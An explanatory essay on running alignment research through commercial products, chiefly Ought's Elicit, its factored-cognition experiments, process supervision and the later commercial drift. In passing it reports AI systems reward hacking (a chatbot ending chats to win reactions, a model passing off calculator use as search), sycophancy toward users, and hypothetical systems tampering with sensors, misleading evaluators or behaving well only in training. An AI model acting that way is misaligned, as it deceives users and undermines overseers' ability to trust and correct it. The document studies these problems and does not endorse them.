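# Running Alignment Research Through a Commercial Product

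## What does it mean to do alignment research through a product?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. Most organisations devoted to AI safety are nonprofits, according to the forum post *Why AI safety should be for profit*, and nonprofits typically rely on grants and donations. Some organisations instead do part of their research through a product. They release an AI system that people use and often pay for, and they use the revenue, or what they learn from how people use it, for further research. Ought, a small nonprofit, built the research assistant Elicit for this purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI companies, sell the general assistants Claude and ChatGPT.

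Alignment research comes in two broad kinds, which Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) calls "alignment capabilities" and "alignment science". The first develops new ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The second tries to find out whether the training succeeded and whether it will keep working in stronger models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, includes a step before these two. Its chapter on developing trustworthy systems starts with defining what a system is for, then covers building it and checking that it works as specified.

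Commercial incentives favor some of these kinds of work over others. A better training method often makes a model easier to sell. Safety researchers have argued for years over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, was really safety research, given how much money it makes. Anthropic said it was, because several of its later safety methods depended on RLHF. A study showing that a popular method will fail in stronger models has no such obvious commercial value.

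### Four jobs for a product

Most obviously, a product can pay for alignment research. Anthropic needs money because it believes safety researchers must study the largest models, since some dangers may appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic argued that renting access to another company's model isn't enough, because a laboratory has to develop models itself to experiment with their training or examine their inner workings. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). Mowshowitz also reported that the company had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand, so it is hard to say whether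 subscribers or investors cover a given safety researcher's salary. Sales probably also help indirectly, by persuading investors that more sales will follow.

A product can also supply realistic data through its production traffic, the conversations and tasks that users send to it. Safety tests, however, often use prompts that researchers wrote by hand or picked because they were likely to make a model fail. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) questioned whether such tests are a good guide to ordinary use, because they cover too little and over-represent hard cases, and because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Working at OpenAI, they took about 1.3 million past ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. This would have exposed a habit called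 "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 before its release. The model used a browser tool as a calculator and presented the action as a search (OpenAI, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026).

A product also tests a method under real demands. A technique can do well in experiments and still be too slow or clumsy for anyone to keep using. Ought wanted to know whether AI could handle hard problems by splitting them into small questions that people can check separately, an approach called factored cognition. It built the approach into Elicit, where working researchers needed the answers. BlueDot's *AI safety needs startups* makes a similar point about sales: "Revenue is a reality check." Revenue shows whether people want a product. It is weak evidence that a method makes a system safe, because buyers quickly notice slow answers but are badly placed to notice a model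 that misleads them skillfully.

Finally, the product is meant to show other firms that a safer design can compete. In 2023, Anthropic hoped that other developers would invest in alignment work if they saw it make models more valuable to customers. It gave RLHF as its example of safety research with economic value. It is hard to establish whether rivals have copied a particular company. Other laboratories have safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, but Dubach pointed out in *Two Anthropics* that shared regulatory pressure could also explain the resemblance.

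A single product doesn't have to do all four jobs. Williams and colleagues excluded traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise and from the API, which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models, so business customers brought OpenAI revenue but no data for that study. Elicit was nearly the opposite in 2022. It gave Ought a live test of its method, but Ought was only experimenting with asking users for donations, as its staff explained in Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session.

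### How users' reactions get into a model

Data from a product can inform researchers, and it can also change the model directly. Most of the trouble with customer feedback starts with how it changes the model.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes post-training in plain terms. Developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the developers' software scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score is the reward signal. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

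People can't rate every response in a training run, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers at Meta used a reward model that estimated how likely a user was to leave a "Love" reaction on a reply, and trained chatbots with different weights on that estimate. They compared the chatbots in an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product. Each version handled at least a million prompts. Love reactions rose 9.7% above the baseline with a moderate weight and 28% with an aggressive one. The aggressive version also began ending conversations unnecessarily, presumably because warm goodbyes attract Love reactions.

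This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. OpenAI also classifies calculator hacking as reward hacking. Random assignment let the Meta researchers attribute the extra hearts to the change in training rather than to, say, a friendlier group of users that week. But someone had to read the conversations to judge whether the increase was desirable.

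When a model is scored on people's approval, an obvious way to raise the score is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it was sycophantic. The problem varies a good deal by subject. An Anthropic study of requests to Claude for personal guidance, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and treated both as exceptions to the general pattern.

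Companies also watch retention, the share of users who are still active after a set time. They can use it to steer a product without retraining the chatbot. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes a reward model for the chatbot platform Chai, with a dataset of 50 million partial conversations that recorded such things as how many more messages the user sent and whether they asked for a different reply. The unchanged chatbot drafted several replies, the reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. The researchers judged the system by how much retention rose compared with the same chatbot without the reward model. Retention is attractive as a measure because it records what people do, which may differ from what they say they like. But it doesn't distinguish people who return because a product helps them from people who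 return because they can't stop using it.

### Who does this kind of work

How much pressure these measures put on research depends partly on who needs them to go up. At a nonprofit with a tool, there may be nobody who does. One of Ought's founders wrote in *My notes for managees at Ought* that as a nonprofit it had "no obligation to make a commercially successful product", and would pursue commercial success only so far as it served the mission. Ought thought that balancing users' needs against research would be harder in a for-profit company. But a nonprofit depends on donors, who have limits and preferences of their own.

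A start-up selling safety technology faces a different trade-off, because the safety work is itself the product. It might sell software that monitors AI systems for bad behaviour, or that helps a bank comply with rules on AI. The forum post *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* argues for this model on the grounds that venture capital can grow such a firm faster than donations can. Its guess is that companies will eventually spend a mid-to-high single-digit percentage of their AI budgets on risk and compliance. It also predicts that many of these start-ups will begin with short-term safety problems, since those are the ones customers have.

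A reader of *The case for AGI safety products* who was thinking of building safety monitors worried that they might in practice be "things that make AI more reliable for using in a commercial context". Reliability is useful, but if the main effect is to speed up the sale of systems that nobody can yet oversee, the gain for alignment is doubtful. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* is sympathetic to safety start-ups but concedes that profit-driven solutions alone are unlikely to address some of the gravest dangers, including misaligned systems that threaten human existence. Replying to critics of *AI safety needs startups*, its writer said they knew of too few derailed safety start-ups to call the problem structural. That is fair, but a short list of failures in a young industry is weak evidence that the problem isn't structural.

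Frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models, sell a general assistant and study the same models they sell. All four jobs apply to them at once, and they also have competitors and very large investors. Some are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that a US company makes before selling shares to the public, lists three things its directors must balance: the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and its chosen purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty doesn't fix how much each should count, and it leaves directors free to decide that a commercial choice serves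 the purpose because the revenue pays for research.

A few laboratories, including Safe Superintelligence, have put off selling anything. They have investors but no customers, which makes them a useful comparison for separating pressure from investors from pressure from customers.

### When has a product reshaped the research?

An organisation's research agenda is the set of questions it has chosen to study and the methods to which it has committed people and computing power. Agendas change all the time. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its research plans were "more like short-term bets" which it expected to alter as it learned more, so a dropped project at Anthropic is, by itself, what the company said would happen. Showing that product pressure reshaped an agenda takes three things:

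- a record of what the organisation planned to study;
- a record of what changed, such as a team it closed, a method it dropped or computing power it moved elsewhere;
- evidence linking the change to customers, revenue or competition, such as an internal memo, the organisation's own explanation or a detailed account from somebody who was there.

Timing alone can't show that a product caused a change in alignment research. Suppose a laboratory launches an assistant in spring and closes a theory team in autumn. The launch may have drawn people away from the team, or the theory may have stopped producing results. The dates fit both explanations equally well.

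Ought's decision to stop developing Ergo is a real case that fails the test. Ergo was a software library for combining people's forecasts with those of statistical models, and Ought stopped developing it to concentrate on Elicit. When asked, Ought explained that the main obstacle to good forecasts had turned out to be the research and reasoning behind them, rather than forecasting software. That reason involves no customer or competitor, even though the plan and the change are both on record and the growing product was a possible cause.

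Industry-wide patterns also can't show which laboratory gave up which plan, or why. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1,178 AI safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities. They concluded that business incentives increasingly shape the companies' research priorities. Only 4% of the corporate papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial uses, but the universities' share was only 6%, even though they had no product to sell. Such a small gap suggests that something besides commerce is keeping researchers away, and Strauss and colleagues stress that outsiders can't get the data. Their finding that only academics still worked on ethics and bias is better evidence of commercial influence, but it doesn't explain any one laboratory's decisions.

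Older industries offer some reason to expect commercial interests to influence research agendas. Alice Fabbri and other researchers in Sydney reviewed 36 articles on corporate influence over research agendas in various fields, and Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion* reported that 19 of them showed industry favouring work that could lead to something to sell. The findings are more mixed for universities that collaborate with industry. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on*, a paper on biomedical research, cites some studies that found agendas shifting towards private needs and others that found no significant skew. It also notes that many of these studies relied on surveys and interviews, and that researchers may not notice outside influences on their own choice of topic.

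This is a good reason to prefer documents to recollections, but documents are incomplete too. If a scientist never proposes a project because everyone knows it won't help the next release, there is no plan or cancellation to find. The three requirements will therefore miss some cases in which an organisation's product influenced its research. A change that meets them isn't necessarily bad, either. If a laboratory drops a project because its customers' conversations have revealed a more serious fault, the product has changed the agenda and probably improved it.

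## Why did Ought build Elicit for its alignment research?

Ought built Elicit largely because it had trouble learning from its earlier experiments. Between 2018 and 2020 it had groups of people solve problems and judge arguments in small pieces. The results were mostly weak, and Ought couldn't tell whether the method was bad or the problems were unsuitable. A tool for researchers would supply tasks that people already needed done.

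### Testing the idea on people

The method was factored cognition, and Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. That's enough to look up facts and do some calculations, but not to learn a branch of physics you've never heard of. Suppose you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that you get its answer immediately. If each copy can delegate to 100 more, you have 10,100 assistants after two rounds, and none of them needs to understand the whole problem.

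Ought's interest in this came from a difficulty with training models. Developers can train a model when they can clearly measure its success or easily judge its answers. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's president and founder, argued in a talk that they can do neither for open-ended questions, such as whether to have a particular medical procedure. But developers can record how people handle the many small steps of such a question and train a model to imitate them. Copies of that model could work together on the whole question, and developers could then train a stronger model to imitate the group, and repeat the process. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed this method, called iterated distillation and amplification. It works only if hard questions can be broken into small ones, and Ought set out to test that using people in place of the models.

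In an early experiment, Ought (2018) tested how people would divide up a problem when its software didn't force them into a tree of questions and answers. *Solving math problems by relay* describes how, from September to November 2018, each player spent ten minutes on a programming puzzle and then passed the code and notes to somebody new to it. The groups solved some puzzles, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player recalled opening ten-page documents that listed every failed attempt but no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read them. The same player made the most progress on self-contained jobs, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

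In 2019 Ought moved from breaking down tasks to breaking down evaluation, as it explained in *What we do and why* (2019). An expert would now do the work, and other people would check it piece by piece. This is closer to overseeing a capable AI system, where the person checking an answer may lack much of the knowledge that went into it.

The experiment with the fullest published data used Roger Ebert's film reviews. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), an expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported each of those with short quotations. A second expert chose quotations to rebut them. Each judge saw one step of the argument with its rebuttals, but not the review, and estimated how likely the step was to hold. Ought accepted the main claim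 only if every step passed.

There were 49 complete arguments, about half of them for false claims. Judges who saw a claim without any argument were right 55% of the time. Accuracy rose to 65% with quotations and 69% with the extra layer of smaller claims. But Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the results, and a different rule lowered the 69% to 55%. Ought also couldn't say whether the extra layer had helped.

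The mistakes are more informative than the averages. The expert supported one false claim, that a film featured high-school activists, with quotations from Ebert's review calling the characters "kids" and "brats". Ebert used those words for immature people in their twenties. The review mentioned elsewhere that one of them had graduated from college, but no short quotation made their age plain. The judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight cases they overlooked the absence of key evidence. This kind of error is worrying for factored cognition because someone who sees only one step can't easily notice what the rest of the text would have added.

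### A bad method or a badly chosen task?

These results are easy to explain away. The organiser of the relay wrote afterwards that the puzzles, the teams or the software could have been to blame. Film reviews may have been an unfair test because they are full of irony and implication. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, announced the film-review results in a forum post. A reader later asked what had happened and what it implied for factored cognition, but the data weren't enough to settle that.

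In its public question-and-answer session in August 2022, Ought said a main reason for working through a product was that, with a particular use in mind, it could pick research tasks that resembled that use. When it did "pure alignment research", choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right method. It could have studied essays, SAT questions, film reviews or forecasts. When a method failed, Ought didn't know whether it would have worked on a simpler version of the task. Its findings also depended so much on the details of each task that it doubted they would apply in real use.

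After its work on film reviews, Ought turned to forecasting, which led it to build Ergo, and then to research tools. Elicit found academic papers, answered questions about them and summarised their findings. Ought chose researchers as its first users partly because they care about good reasoning. It had about 1,500 monthly users by early 2022 and put the number at around 10,000 in August.

The argument about choosing tasks is good, but a product solves only part of the problem. Decomposition's success or failure on medical papers may not carry over to other tasks, such as contracts or the design of a safe AI system. Elicit gave Ought a task worth doing for its own sake and users who could mark an answer as wrong. Ought acknowledged that the choice also suited its own team and agenda. Its staff liked building things, and its method needed people who wanted to reason carefully about hard problems.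 It doubted that it would have built a product if it had been studying another alignment problem, how to get a model's answers to reflect what it has learned.

### Splitting up a question about a clinical trial

A clinical trial is double-blind if neither the participants nor the researchers know who is getting the treatment. Readers of medical papers often need to know this, because people's expectations can distort a result. When somebody asked for an example of a task that Elicit might split up, Ought offered "Was this a double-blind study?" and divided it roughly like this:

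- Were the participants kept in the dark?
  - Did the trial use a placebo?
    - Which paragraphs have to do with placebos?
      - Does this particular paragraph report one?
  - Could participants tell whether they were in the placebo group?
- Were the researchers kept in the dark?

At the bottom of the tree, a model gets one paragraph and one narrow question. It might return a confidence level and the phrases most relevant to the answer. A person can check this in seconds by reading the paragraph. They can check the level above by searching the paper for a passage about placebos that the program skipped. If the final answer is wrong, they can follow the tree down to the step that failed. If a single model read the paper and answered "yes", they would have to read the paper themselves to check the answer.

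Small errors can still add up. Suppose a trial had no placebo, the paper has 40 paragraphs, and the model mistakenly finds a placebo in 2% of paragraphs. If the mistakes are independent and the program reports a placebo whenever any paragraph seems to mention one, it will be wrong about 55% of the time (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). Requiring two paragraphs would reduce these false alarms, but the program would then miss placebos in papers that mention them only once.

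A mistake in selecting paragraphs is harder to spot. If the program leaves out the paragraph that describes the placebo, the conclusion will be false even if every later step is correct about the text it received. A person who checks only the selected paragraphs won't find the mistake.

The way a question is split can also be faulty. Some double-blind trials have no placebo, because the researchers put two active drugs in identical capsules. A program that took "no placebo" to mean "not blinded" would get those trials wrong even if it answered every small question correctly. Language models had a related weakness, called the "compositionality gap". *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) cited a measurement in which a model that had answered every part of a question correctly still got the whole question wrong around 40% of the time. EleutherAI's *Factored cognition*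 tested GPT-3 on nested problems and found that mistakes increased with each layer. Every step had to be right for the answer to be valid, so deeper problems gave the model more chances to fail.

### Why supervise the steps?

Ought wanted the steps to be visible because its main position on alignment was that developers should supervise a system's process instead of its outcomes. In outcome supervision, the usual approach in machine learning, developers choose a score for the final result and adjust the whole system to raise it. In process supervision, they check and train each step according to whether it's sensible. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) compares this to the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected the telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, not because they had launched a hundred telescopes and kept the design that did best.

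Part of the case is practical. Nobody can train a model on the results of thirty-year forecasts or long-term policies, because the results won't arrive in time. If people can break such a task into short steps that make sense individually, they can give feedback on each step today.

The alignment argument is that training on outcomes encourages reward hacking, which becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. A sufficiently capable system might tamper with sensors or mislead its evaluators if that were easier than doing the task. Training the whole system on a final score also can't distinguish a model with good goals from one that behaves well only during training. Ought hoped to reduce these risks by giving each part of the system a job that people understood and training it only for that job.

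Dividing a system into parts isn't enough. MuZero, an AI system that plays board games such as chess and Go, has one network that represents the situation, another that predicts what comes next and a third that evaluates positions and suggests moves. But training adjusts all three together to get high rewards, so the network that predicts what comes next needn't represent the game in a way a person would recognise.

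Ought was fairly pessimistic about process supervision's chances against outcome-based training, which it thought had a stronger pull. It wrote that training all the parts of a system together could almost always improve a single measure, but would soon strip the parts of their separate meanings. In vision and language research, end-to-end training had already replaced more structured systems. Ought would have settled for systems that were mostly process-based, with a little outcome training, by the time AI transformed the world.

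Elicit's second purpose was to be an "existence proof", which other developers would copy out of self-interest. Ought expected early trouble with advanced AI to make the appeal of process supervision obvious, but thought people could switch to it only if somebody had already made it work well. A research paper could show that the approach was possible, but probably not that it would survive competition.

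Some later work supports the general idea. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a reward model trained on the individual steps of mathematical solutions was much more reliable than one trained on final results. OpenAI didn't know whether this would hold outside mathematics, where it's often harder to say whether a step is correct. *Thoughts on process based supervision* traces the idea through Ought to Christiano, and a note in it from January 2025 adds that the idea is now also called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

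### What the research on Elicit found

Reppert and colleagues, who worked at Ought, took their tasks from Elicit and used its existing method as the baseline. That method ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance to a question and gave the top one to text-davinci-002, an OpenAI language model, to write an answer. The researchers compared the answers with ones people had prepared and used a program called ICE to trace each failure to a particular step. They then split up or otherwise changed that step and tested again. All the scores below come from papers they had held back for the final test.

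| Task | Test items | Elicit's existing method | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments did the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each trial compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants stick to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about papers on language processing | 100 | 38% | 69% |

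The placebo task shows how the visible steps helped. Elicit's existing method got 14 trials wrong, all of which had a placebo. Each time, it had failed to select the passage that described the placebo most clearly. The researchers added two remedies. One followed their own reasoning as readers, by identifying the groups in a trial and checking whether any of them looked like a placebo group. The other evaluated every paragraph separately and combined the results. Almost all of the improvement came from the second. The first kept returning the answer that participants might have guessed which group they were in. The researchers had to inspect the steps to learn that the remedy closest to human reasoning had contributed almost nothing.

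But they also wrote a simple keyword rule, which looked for words such as "open-label" and "placebo", and it scored 94% on the same question, a difference of two trials out of 48. The rule scored only 10% when it had to describe the placebo, so it couldn't replace the language model altogether. Still, the 98% is weak evidence that anybody needs factored cognition to find out whether a trial had a placebo.

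The papers reported how well participants stuck to the treatment for only 56 of the 135 groups of participants, so a program that always replied "not mentioned" would have scored about 59% on this question. Elicit scored 53%, and the final version scored 70%. The result on language-processing papers is more encouraging, because the method still worked there even though the researchers had developed it on medical trials.

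Some of the gains had little to do with splitting up questions. For several tasks, the final version used a much stronger model than the original ranker to choose paragraphs, and it gave the answering model worked examples from experts. But the placebo study includes a more direct comparison, in which the researchers put as much of the paper as they could into a single prompt. That scored 69% on whether there was a placebo and 30% on what it was, well below the final version. The researchers thought their decompositions helped mostly by letting the model make better use of long texts. If so, much of the advantage would disappear once a model could read a long paper well without them.

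Reppert and colleagues always had the correct answers and used them to decide which decomposition to keep. This was a sensible way to improve Elicit, but it meant they chose the process by looking at outcomes. Ought had argued for process supervision because it might work where nobody knows the correct outcome, and these experiments didn't test whether it does.

A second line of work began with a feature that didn't work. In 2022 Ought wanted Elicit to summarise several papers together in a sentence or two, but the largest model it could use made up facts and attributed details to the wrong paper. George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, tested a way to catch such errors. They published it from Elicit, which by then was a separate public benefit corporation. Their program divided a summary into claims and had a language model estimate the probability that the sources supported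 each one. It then multiplied the probabilities:

P(summary is correct) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a summary makes ten claims that are each 95% likely to be right, it has only a 60% chance of being entirely right. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which George and Stuhlmüller accepted for simplicity.

They tested the method on 4,000 items from HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs each document with a faithful summary and one containing a subtle fabrication. With ChatGPT, checking claims separately was 71.2% accurate, ten points better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. With the stronger GPT-4, it was 76.2% accurate and step-by-step reasoning was 75.5% accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. This is only one benchmark and two models, but the stronger model removed nearly all the benefit of decomposition.

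Decomposition helped more when the task was to correct a summary. George and Stuhlmüller took 200 anonymised searches from Elicit's users and had several models summarise eight abstracts for each. GPT-4 made an estimated 0.84 unsupported claims per summary. Asking it to find and fix its own mistakes in a single step increased the detected errors by more than a third. Checking the summary sentence by sentence and then revising it lowered the estimate to 0.46. The same process lowered Claude 2's estimate from 1.55 to 0.95. However, they measured the improvement with the same kind of automatic check that produced the corrections, so some of the revised summaries may score better without being more accurate.

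George and Stuhlmüller's most telling result for alignment was that contractors without specialist knowledge agreed with one another only 38% of the time on which claims were unsupported. Many errors were slight, such as exaggerating a finding or linking two results that the original researchers had kept separate. George and Stuhlmüller thought they would have missed many of them without GPT-4's criticisms. This difficulty in spotting errors arose in ordinary searches by Elicit's users, and it's a small example of the problem that alignment researchers expect to face with much stronger systems.

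### What Ought admitted about the arrangement

Ought acknowledged in the 2022 question-and-answer session that what was good for its research wasn't always good for the product. An impressive demonstration might not be useful to anyone yet, and Ought might learn nothing new about alignment from building the features users wanted most. Some product problems might need only a larger model. Ought also worried that it would "over-apply the decomposition hammer" because decomposition was the method it wanted to study. The models of the time could barely do the work of crowd workers, which limited what Ought could learn from them about overseeing stronger systems.

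In designing Elicit, Ought had to balance users' immediate needs against its research goals. A short answer saves users time, but showing the working gives them a reason to trust the answer. Ought could work around the weaknesses of current models, which helped users immediately, or build features that would improve as models did. It believed that too many crowd-pleasing features would leave process supervision unproven, while too much research would show that it was interesting without showing that it was useful.

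One of Ought's plans for Elicit's data could easily have brought back outcome training. Ought wanted to record users' questions and the answers they got, so that it could later train a single model to replace an expensive chain of steps. The training could also use users' "not good" marks on answers. But users would usually be judging the finished answer, so a model trained on enough of those judgments would be learning from outcomes, with fewer intermediate steps for anyone to inspect.

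Elicit also changed which questions Ought studied. After the film-review experiment, Ought had planned to test deeper arguments, with perhaps five layers, and to evaluate claims about whole collections of books. By 2023 its main published results concerned placebos and participant numbers, and Reppert and colleagues described their decompositions as still fairly simple. Ought documented its earlier plan and explained that the product helped it choose tasks, so this is a reasonably clear case of a product reshaping research. Ought gained problems it could measure but gave up, at least for a while, the deep trees that the most ambitious version of factored cognition depends on.

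Ought still judged that combining the product and the research had helped overall, because the product kept the research realistic and the research improved the product. Ought also said it could easily imagine the combination hurting other teams or agendas.

### Do hard problems come apart?

Critics of factored cognition often point to ordinary companies. Employees divide up work, but they also spend much of the day explaining it to each other, because the best fix for a problem in one part may be a change in another. A lawyer who doesn't know what a client wants and a client who doesn't know the law will often write a worse contract than one person who knows both. If a safety plan requires people or models to split every problem again and again, a single piece that won't split can ruin the plan. Even if everyone means well, people in a large enough group may pass persuasive answers upwards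 more easily than correct ones.

Defenders reply that copies of one model have no careers to protect and can learn an elaborate routine once and reuse it thousands of times. They add that companies achieve things no individual could. These differences are real but only partly answer the criticism. The relay players still lost much of their time to catching up, even though they weren't competing with each other.

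Ought's critics attacked a stronger claim than the one it made. Ought didn't expect to avoid end-to-end training entirely, and thought that reducing it would help "even on the margin". Part of its research was to find out where decomposition was useful or competitive. Its results suggest that decomposition works well when the main difficulty is finding information. For example, you can check whether one paragraph mentions a placebo without reading the others. Judging whether a trial's whole design makes sense is harder to split up, like judging the tone of a film review, and Ought published no comparable success on that kind of task.

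### Can the small parts be trusted?

Someone in the 2022 session asked why the models doing the small steps couldn't be misaligned too. Ought replied that smaller models would be less able to scheme unnoticed, and that narrow tasks make it easier to collect good feedback and probe for failures. It didn't rely on Elicit only giving advice, because it saw little difference between advice and action in a system with human-level general abilities.

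This is plausible for a model that only decides whether a paragraph mentions a placebo, but it doesn't describe much of what Ought ran. Reppert and colleagues used text-davinci-002, a large general model, for most of the difficult steps. Ought reached it through OpenAI's servers, so Ought could read the model's answers but couldn't examine its inner workings. Giving such a model a small question limits what it sees and what it's supposed to do, but the model is still large. The same person also worried that a collection of harmless parts might together pursue the wrong goal very effectively. Ought answered that people could inspect how the parts fitted together, which again depends on the structure staying simple enough to understand.

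### Would Elicit speed up AI in general?

A commenter on Ought's 2022 plan pointed out that a tool that helps people do research will also help those making AI more powerful, and asked whether Ought should focus less on a widely used product and more on designing safe systems. Ought replied that it expected Elicit to reduce the risk of catastrophe overall, by improving how people think about such risks and moving the field towards systems that are easier to align. It also argued that if Elicit turned out to be extremely useful for building stronger AI, it would be extremely useful for safety research too.

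The last argument is weaker than it looks. Helping both fields equally would bring powerful AI closer without putting safety research any further ahead, and safety researchers may need time more than faster literature reviews. Ought partly recognised this. It said it would favour safety researchers, admitted it wasn't yet doing so very well, and promised to change its plans if the downsides outweighed the benefits. A general research product was an awkward way to help one small field, especially since many of Elicit's users worked in biomedicine and psychology.

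## What happens to the research when the product becomes a company?

In September 2023, Ought sold Elicit to a new company, also called Elicit, and most of Ought's staff went with it. In August 2022, Stuhlmüller, one of Ought's founders, had answered questions on a forum about the organization's work. He described the tension between building a product and doing alignment research, and imagined that Ought would have "a harder time making good choices here if we were a for-profit". Ought had also written on an older page of its website that, as a nonprofit, it could "afford to take the long view".

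The spin-out offers a rough test of that guess, because the legal form changed while the founders and the product stayed the same. But language models also improved greatly over the same years, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the legal change.

### How Ought sold Elicit

The people who were going to run the new company had a reason to want Ought's technology at a low price, so Ought left the decision to three directors with no conflicts of interest in the new company. These were Owain Evans, who had worked on the film-review experiment, Paul Christiano, whose training proposal had inspired much of Ought's research, and Owen Cotton-Barratt. Nonprofit lawyers advised them, and they got an independent valuation of the intellectual property. These steps protected the donors who had paid for the technology, but not the research itself, since a buyer could pay a fair price and then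 stop the research.

Ought's board thought the stake Ought received in Elicit made the sale financially prudent, apart from the mission. If Elicit returns profits to its investors, Ought may resume its activities and could then pay for research that Elicit has no commercial reason to do. But the board didn't disclose the size of the stake or announce that Ought would have a veto over Elicit's plans or a seat on Elicit's board. Ought's future now depends on Elicit's profits, so it has a reason not to object if Elicit puts sales first.

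Moving most of the staff to Elicit kept together a team that knew how to build systems out of small, checkable steps. But Ought had only ten people in 2022, and after the sale it expected to do very little for several years. If Elicit gave up on factored cognition, Ought would have hardly anyone left to continue it.

Elicit raised $9 million and became a public benefit corporation. It took over Ought's mission of ensuring that progress in machine learning helps people reach good answers to challenging questions. That mission is so broad that the directors could abandon process supervision, or alignment research altogether, and still truthfully claim to be pursuing it.

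The board argued mainly that the sale would let Elicit raise money and grow. In 2022, Ought had considered the less drastic option of staying a nonprofit and launching commercial spin-off products, such as a service that let organisations run Elicit on their own documents. The board didn't explain why it preferred to sell everything.

### From charity researchers to drug companies

In 2022, Ought was closely studying how independent researchers in the effective altruism movement worked, with particular help from GiveWell, which recommends charities. By April 2026, Elicit had held more than 500 conversations with leading drug companies and outside advisers, according to its blog.

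In February 2025 Elicit announced $22 million in new investment, at a valuation of $100 million. It had more than 400,000 monthly users, about forty times as many as in August 2022, and planned to "expand beyond academic research". Academics and other individuals were still the largest group of users in 2026, co-founder Jungwon Byun said in *Radically Better Reasoning*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. But by then seven of the twenty largest life-science companies were also customers. Their biologists use Elicit to rank possible targets for new drugs, and their commercial teams use it to decide how to launch a drug and to defend its price to regulators and insurers.

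In *What's going on in AI?* (2026), part of a letter to its investors, Elicit predicted that AI would match the human researchers at leading laboratories by around 2030, and warned that society wasn't on track to deal with the risks, including misaligned AI. Elicit wanted to help with decisions about those risks, but wrote that "we can't start with problems that don't have good revenue potential", so it looked for a profitable field that resembled the problems it cared about.

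The best fit so far was health economics, which estimates whether a drug's benefits justify its cost. These estimates are hard to check, and making them requires combining science, economics and regulation. Decisions about AI policy have the same difficulties. Elicit also listed three drawbacks. Much of health economics is persuading authorities that a drug is worth buying, which Elicit hoped to offset by helping the regulators too. The field isn't central to managing AI, and it's easier than the hardest political or alignment decisions because it can draw on clinical trials and patients' records.

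This case meets all three requirements for showing that a product reshaped a research agenda. In October 2023, just after the spin-out, Elicit planned to support alignment research and AI policy and to demonstrate process supervision to AI laboratories. By 2026 it had put health economics first, a choice it connects to revenue in its letter to investors. The change may not be permanent, since Elicit also describes plans in the letter to expand into policy and government.

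Elicit also has a commercial reason to compete on whatever it can measure, a less obvious pressure that may matter more in the long run. It wants to help with questions whose answers are hard to check, but the letter points out that organisations like to buy things with "clean measurable payoffs". A customer who can't tell whether an answer is right also can't easily tell whether Elicit is better than a cheaper tool. In the summer of 2026, Elicit published two posts about its results on BioASQ, a benchmark that tests how well search systems find biomedical papers. Finding papers is useful, but it's one of the easier parts of good reasoning to check.

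Elicit's published work has changed too. Between September 2023 and January 2025, its blog carried a statement on AI safety, George and Stuhlmüller's study of hallucinations, an essay arguing that safer AI can be immediately valuable to companies, and an essay against reinforcement learning. Of the about twenty posts it published in 2026, only the investor letter is clearly about the dangers of advanced AI. Most of the others announce features or address the drug industry.

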